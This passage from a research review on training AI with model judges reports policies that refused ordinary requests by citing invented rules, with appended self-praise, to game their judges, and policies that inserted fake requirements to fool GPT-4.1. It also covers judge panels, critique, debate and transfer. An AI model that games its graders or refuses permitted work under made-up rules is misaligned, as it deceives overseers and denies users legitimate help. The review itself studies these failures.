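Policies hacked every judge that did not reason, at all four judge sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their training rewards approached the maximum of 9 while the scores the large model gave them fell. With a larger judge, the large model's scores usually peaked higher and fell later. With the reasoning judges, they kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 updates.

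The sharp rise came from a trick that appeared in all 100 responses the researchers inspected from a small Llama policy. The policy refused each request by citing a rule it had made up to forbid that request. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, for instance, the policy wrote that it was not allowed to write essays. After each refusal, it added a line marking the end of the response and a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to target this trick, but the model still gave the refusals high scores.

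The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing each response with one from a fixed baseline model. On creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 chose the small policy's responses 89.6% of the time, which ranked the policy just above DeepSeek-R1. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, the policy won only 39.1% of comparisons. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It inserted extra requirements that its own response already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the exploit does not appear in every model.

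The judges' agreement with the large model on ordinary responses did not predict these outcomes. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Large model's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Low |
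| 4 billion, reasoning imitated from the large model | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning imitated from the large model | 89.3 | High |

The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it scored well because it had learned from the large model's reasoning. It probably also learned the large model's mistakes, so the evaluator gave high scores to the same bad answers that the judge did. An evaluator can catch reward hacking only if its mistakes differ from those of the training judge.

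### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether a panel of judges from different companies provides this independence. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people counted as the right answer.

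If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges can be worth anywhere from one independent vote, if they always fail together, to nine, if their errors are uncorrelated. The measured correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

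The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603, and the average correlation was only slightly higher within families than between them. Asking the judges to reason first lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Giving more accurate judges more weight, even with access to the right answers, improved the majority vote by just 0.2 points.

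Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and if the models read them more strictly than most people do, they would appear to be wrong together. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, it had 1.99. Kohli did not test scores for long open-ended answers, where the correlation could differ.

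At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of three judges is equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68 independent votes. Such a panel can still expose a weak training judge's faults, as it did in the rubric experiments, but its members may share other faults.

### Judges that preferred machine prose to expert prose

Writing has no answer key, but experts have produced many good examples. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article, reports that Meta researchers used published computer-science papers to test model judges. They removed a section from a paper, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the original section with the replacement, in both orders.

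The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the machine-written section scored higher every time. Meta's researchers found that these rubrics tended to penalize authors for leaving things out on purpose and to reward broad coverage and fluent wording. The medical rubrics described earlier had a similar bias, since they mostly gave credit for including content.

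These percentages show a failure of judgment only if the expert sections were better, which Meta's method assumes. An informal test in the essay *On Slop* supports the assumption. Its author ranked human-written text and a model's rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while a model judge preferred it in 5%. This is one person's taste, but it suggests that the disagreement between human and model judges can be very large.

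*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a later paper by the Meta team, describes how they realigned the graders:

1. Take passages by experts, split each into an opening and a continuation, and have the current model write its own continuation.
2. Train a rubric writer to produce criteria that score the expert's continuation as far above the model's as possible.
3. Train the policy on these criteria with reinforcement learning.
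4. Return to the first step with the improved policy, until the rubric writer can no longer find a difference.

In a preliminary test with 52 sections from 13 papers, the expert sections scored 4.2 points below the machine-written ones on papers held back for validation. After seven rounds of revising the rubric instructions, they scored 2.76 points above. On a scale where expert writing scores 10, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained afterward reached 9.60 for sections of papers when scored with the least favorable of three learned rubrics. It improved from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles, where GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

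The human check had 38 judgments. Researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to its untrained version 16 times out of 18. Readers of stories preferred it 19 times out of 20. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin would give at least 16 heads in 18 tosses only about once in 1,500 attempts. The larger weakness is that people compared the trained model with a weak baseline, which does not show that it writes as well as experts. Nearly half of the judgments also came from the researchers themselves.

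The method also rewards any feature that separates expert text from the model's text, whether or not it reflects quality. For example, if experts use more abbreviations, the rubric writer can widen the gap by rewarding abbreviations. The end of training also does not prove that the gap has closed, because the rubric writer may have failed to find the remaining differences.

Ye and Benton (2026) keep experts involved throughout training. They use a model to imitate expert judgment, train a policy on the model's judgments, and stop when the policy begins to exploit them. They then collect new written feedback from experts on a few responses, use it to update the imitation, and resume training. The experts can correct faults that appear during training, but only those they can recognize.

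### Helping a weaker grader

Developers can also make errors easier for the grader to see. A second model can write a critique that lists possible flaws in a response, and the grader then checks each one. Confirming that a program fails on an empty list takes less skill than thinking to test that case. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write such critiques of code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

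The main weakness of critiques is that the critic can invent flaws and persuade the grader to reject good work. People working with McAleese and colleagues' critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone. The strongest evidence that critiques can help train another model comes from DeepSeekMath-V2, where confirmed critiques replaced expert labels in the last two rounds. But those critiques concerned proofs, in which a claimed error either exists or doesn't. Wen and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely tested such aids on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

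A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested one on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both provers' new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

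The verifier became harder to fool. People working under time limits became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it ended up less accurate than a model trained only to get right answers. More fundamentally, the game needs an answer key to determine which solutions are correct, so it could help on tasks without a key only if the clear style carries over to them.

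In a debate, two models argue for different answers and criticize each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, so each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with stories from the same collection as Wen and colleagues' reading task. The judges could not read the story, but they saw quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

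Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by selecting among sampled arguments, not by reinforcement learning. Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and the judge's accuracy improved by about 4 percentage points. Reading comprehension suits debate because a short quotation can settle a dispute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case in 2020, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can find. The honest debater may then lose despite knowing that the conclusion is false.

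### Measuring a grader without an answer key

The most direct test is to have experts with enough time and access to the sources check a random sample of the grader's verdicts. The sample has to be fairly large. If the grader is wrong 20% of the time, checking 18 verdicts gives an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points at 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 verdicts. Some of the responses should also be judged by several experts independently, because a grader's agreement with experts means little where they disagree with one another.

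Judges from other model families are most useful for choosing what the experts should examine. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items it judged unanimously and 63.1% of the rest. Disagreement is therefore an inexpensive way to find doubtful items, but experts still need to examine some of the items on which the judges agree, because the judges can all make the same error.

Consistency tests don't require an expert. A judge should change its verdict when a researcher reverses the meaning of a criterion or of the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often did not. They also trained simple classifiers on the rubric text alone, and these classifiers predicted the judges' verdicts to some extent. These tests can show that a judge is unreliable, but a judge that passes may still be consistently wrong.

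For some tasks, developers can record a grader's scores and compare them months later with outcomes the grader doesn't control, such as whether a forecast came true, a program kept running in use, or other laboratories replicated an experiment. These outcomes arrive too late to guide each training update. Luck or later decisions may also affect them, so a fair comparison needs many cases. User satisfaction is a poor substitute because misleading answers can satisfy users too.

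The quickest way to test a grader is to train a policy on checkable tasks using only the grader's verdicts, and to use the answer key only to measure how often the grader was right. Wen and colleagues ran roughly this experiment. The measurement has to continue throughout training, because the grader may miss more errors as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

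Testing a grader on mathematics or code problems whose answers are hidden from it can show that it is unreliable there, but a grader that does well on them may still judge essays badly. The test tasks should therefore resemble the real ones in length, in the time and information the grader has, and in how easily a wrong answer can be made to look right.

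## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

When no grader is reliable, developers can limit training to tasks that a program can check and rely on transfer, which means that skill learned on one kind of task improves performance on another. If practice on mathematics and code also made a model better at essays and medical advice, developers would need judges and rubrics much less.

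### The case for transfer and the doubts about it

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) describes transfer as the leading AI companies' main research bet. Supporters expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings to learn general habits, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague goal for weeks. The model could then learn the details of a particular job from the material it is given, without further training.

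The companies have invested heavily in this kind of practice. Lambert estimates that there are about a million training environments, each consisting of a task and the software needed to attempt and score it. He also cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. However, DeepSeek also trained R1 on general prompts with learned rewards, and OpenAI's olympiad team said it had new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, so this investment doesn't mean that companies rely on transfer alone.

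In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss whether models could learn skills on games and code, where data is plentiful, and apply them in areas where data is scarce. Narayanan expects models will often have to learn inside real organizations, which would slow progress, but he agrees that people should watch for this kind of transfer.

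Patel doubts that skill carries over far enough. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model may get worse when it handles longer texts than it did in training. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel argues, it is unlikely to carry over from office tasks to building a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which concerned only the length of the text. Yang found that a short training run on hard physics problems did not help with other hard problems, which is firmer evidence that gains can fail to carry over.

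### What experiments on transfer have found

The cleanest test would train a model on mathematics alone, then compare its essays or advice with those the model produced before that training. Huang and colleagues ran part of this test in their work on checkers, where training on mathematics with a rule-based checker also improved their model's score in general science. But the science questions also had definite answers, so this is transfer from one checkable subject to another.

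*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares published models that other teams trained mainly on mathematics with four new models trained on ordinary user requests. On three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark, the new models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average. This shows that mathematics training is a poor substitute for chat training, though it may still have some effect on chat. The mathematics models came from different training pipelines, and some had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions rather than from rewards.

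Their main experiment was better controlled. It tested whether reasoning before answering, which RLVR made common in mathematics, also helps in conversation when the model is trained to do it there. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a response to one of about 7,500 real user requests. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the response. For every model trained this way, the researchers used the same requests, reward model and algorithm to train a counterpart that answered without writing out its reasoning first.

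The table shows average scores on the three chat benchmarks after GRPO training. "Worked examples" means the model was first trained to imitate about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini. The Instruct models had already received instruction training from their developers.

| Starting model | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no worked examples | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worked examples | 32.1 | 35.4 |
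| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worked examples | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no worked examples | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, worked examples | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked examples | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning helped in all six comparisons. The Llama results are important because some Qwen models have improved even with random rewards. But practice on chat mattered much more than reasoning. In the second row, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model that answers directly from 7.1 to 32.1, and the reasoning model scored only 3.3 points higher. The reasoning model was already 4.4 points ahead after the worked examples, so its advantage did not come from reinforcement learning. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points during reinforcement learning.

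Reasoning also lowered some scores. With worked examples, the Qwen2.5-7B model that reasoned before answering scored 67.3 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.8 for the version that didn't. The corresponding Llama model lost 3.3 points on creative writing.

Language models graded the chat benchmarks, and a policy can learn to score higher with such judges without giving better responses. Both versions of each model trained with the same reward model, which should cancel some of this effect, but a policy that reasons first could be better at finding responses that the reward model overrates. None of the benchmarks focused on medical or legal advice, where a fluent mistake does more harm than in casual conversation.

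### How large the gap was in late 2026

AI research is a useful place to look for a gap between skill on checkable tasks and skill on other tasks, because it involves both. A program can score whether a change makes training faster, but not whether a question was worth asking. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

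They cite an experiment that all three of them helped run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

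The agents did all the engineering without help. Their failures were mostly failures of judgment:

- They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward.
- They finished with hours to spare and less than half of the money for model use spent.

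The agents also had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents could not use this feedback well, and responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Still, the evidence covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It also comes from a single period, so it can show a gap but not that the gap is growing. Companies have since released stronger models.

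OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work that the company's researchers delegate to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that some of the increase could come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

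Judging by the report's success rates, a task's difficulty depends on more than whether the result can be checked. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though such code can be tested.

The interviews give more direct evidence about open-ended skill. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment but credited the company's coding agent with helping to produce key ideas for its latest model. In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI wrote that its systems could do well-defined research tasks, but people still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour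 tasks needed at least one human intervention.

### Tests of research judgment

The strongest result on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with limited computing time. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. This kept the models' coding ability from affecting the comparison.

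The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best human expert needs 23 processor-hours of experiments to reach a certain result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2.3. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best attempts by 24 experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final results have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent gain is mainly in how quickly models reach a given result.

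TasteVal shows that a model can choose good experiments when someone has already picked the problem and the measure of success. Models do worse at choosing the problem, which is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done hardly better than guessing.

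Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (*IdeaTaste*, 2026) seem to have found the opposite. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A model can choose a popular direction without finding an outstanding question in it, and a well-designed study can differ from the one researchers happened to carry out.

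Ratings of research proposals are also an imperfect guide to results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the human projects higher.

None of these measures can separate transfer from direct training, because the companies don't publish their training data. Opus 5.5 may choose experiments well because it learned to plan while solving mathematics problems, or because Anthropic trained it on thousands of research tasks like those in TasteVal. Keeping the test problems secret, as Jaffe and Sherburn do, rules out practice on those exact problems but not on similar ones. Poor results are easier to interpret, because they show that the models' training, whatever it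 included, had not yet given them the judgment these tests require.

### Why cheap repetition matters too

Patel argues that checkability is only half of what makes a task trainable. His example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. A program can often check the outcome, such as whether the right item was ordered, yet in June 2026 he saw much slower progress there than in mathematics and code.

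Patel's explanation is that a task also has to be "grindable," meaning many copies of the model can attempt it from exactly the same starting point. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a piece of software, but they can't all try the same purchase on Amazon because the company would detect and block them. Patel mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good training data with images and the roughly one million tokens that an hour of video takes up. He presents no measurements that would separate these causes from the lack of repetition.

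The training algorithms support his argument, though. With only one response in a group, GRPO's advantage is always zero. PPO can use a single attempt, but the network that supplies its baseline needs many training examples. Scoring steps by sampling continuations requires even more repetition.

Developers can get around the problem by building copies of common websites and applications. Patel thinks this takes too much work at present, but expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate copies themselves. Winning a court case or an election is harder to simulate. The outcome may be clear, but it takes months or years to arrive, and nobody can replay the same case or campaign a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Essays are different because a model can write a thousand versions in minutes, but no program can determine which is best.

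For tasks that can't be repeated, Patel proposes learning from real work. One method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two versions of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher has the full record of a long work session, and the student, which doesn't see that record, is trained to predict what the teacher would write. Training needs no score for the outcome, and it gives the student feedback on every token. But the student can learn only what the teacher inferred from the session, including the teacher's mistakes.

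In Patel's scenario for the end of 2027, a user approves or rejects a week of the model's work, and the model trains on the weeks the user approves. People sometimes approve work whose faults they can't see, so this brings back the problem that transfer was supposed to avoid.

### Rewriting open tasks so that a program can check them

Developers can also change the task itself by fixing the question, specifying the form of the answer, and keeping only the part that has a definite result. The table's last column gives examples of what each change removes.

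| Open task | Checkable version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a patient | Choose one of four treatments | Asking about symptoms, conveying urgency, explaining risks |
| Work in a company's software | Reach a set result in a copy of the application | Unexpected changes and other people's reactions |
| Propose research | Match papers published the following year | Good ideas that nobody pursued |
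| Do AI research | Improve a fixed score within a time limit | Choosing the question and recognizing a dead end |

Multiple choice also weakens the incentive for sound reasoning. Suppose that 30% of a policy's responses use sound reasoning and that 90% of those reach the right answer. If responses with flawed reasoning are right 2% of the time when the policy has to write its own answer, sound reasoning has an average advantage of +1.37 under GRPO. With four options, flawed reasoning may succeed 25% of the time by guessing, and the advantage of sound reasoning falls to +0.92. The policy can also learn to eliminate implausible options, which doesn't help with a patient whose case comes without a list of options.

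Rubrics preserve more of the original task because they divide the judgment into several criteria, but they still leave out whatever their writers did not anticipate. A fixed score leaves out much more. In PostTrainBench, for instance, an agent trains small language models and a program measures how well they answer a set of questions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from such a score how to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize when to start over. Their agents lacked these skills. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* similarly concludes that agents often failed where real research differs from the benchmark setting.
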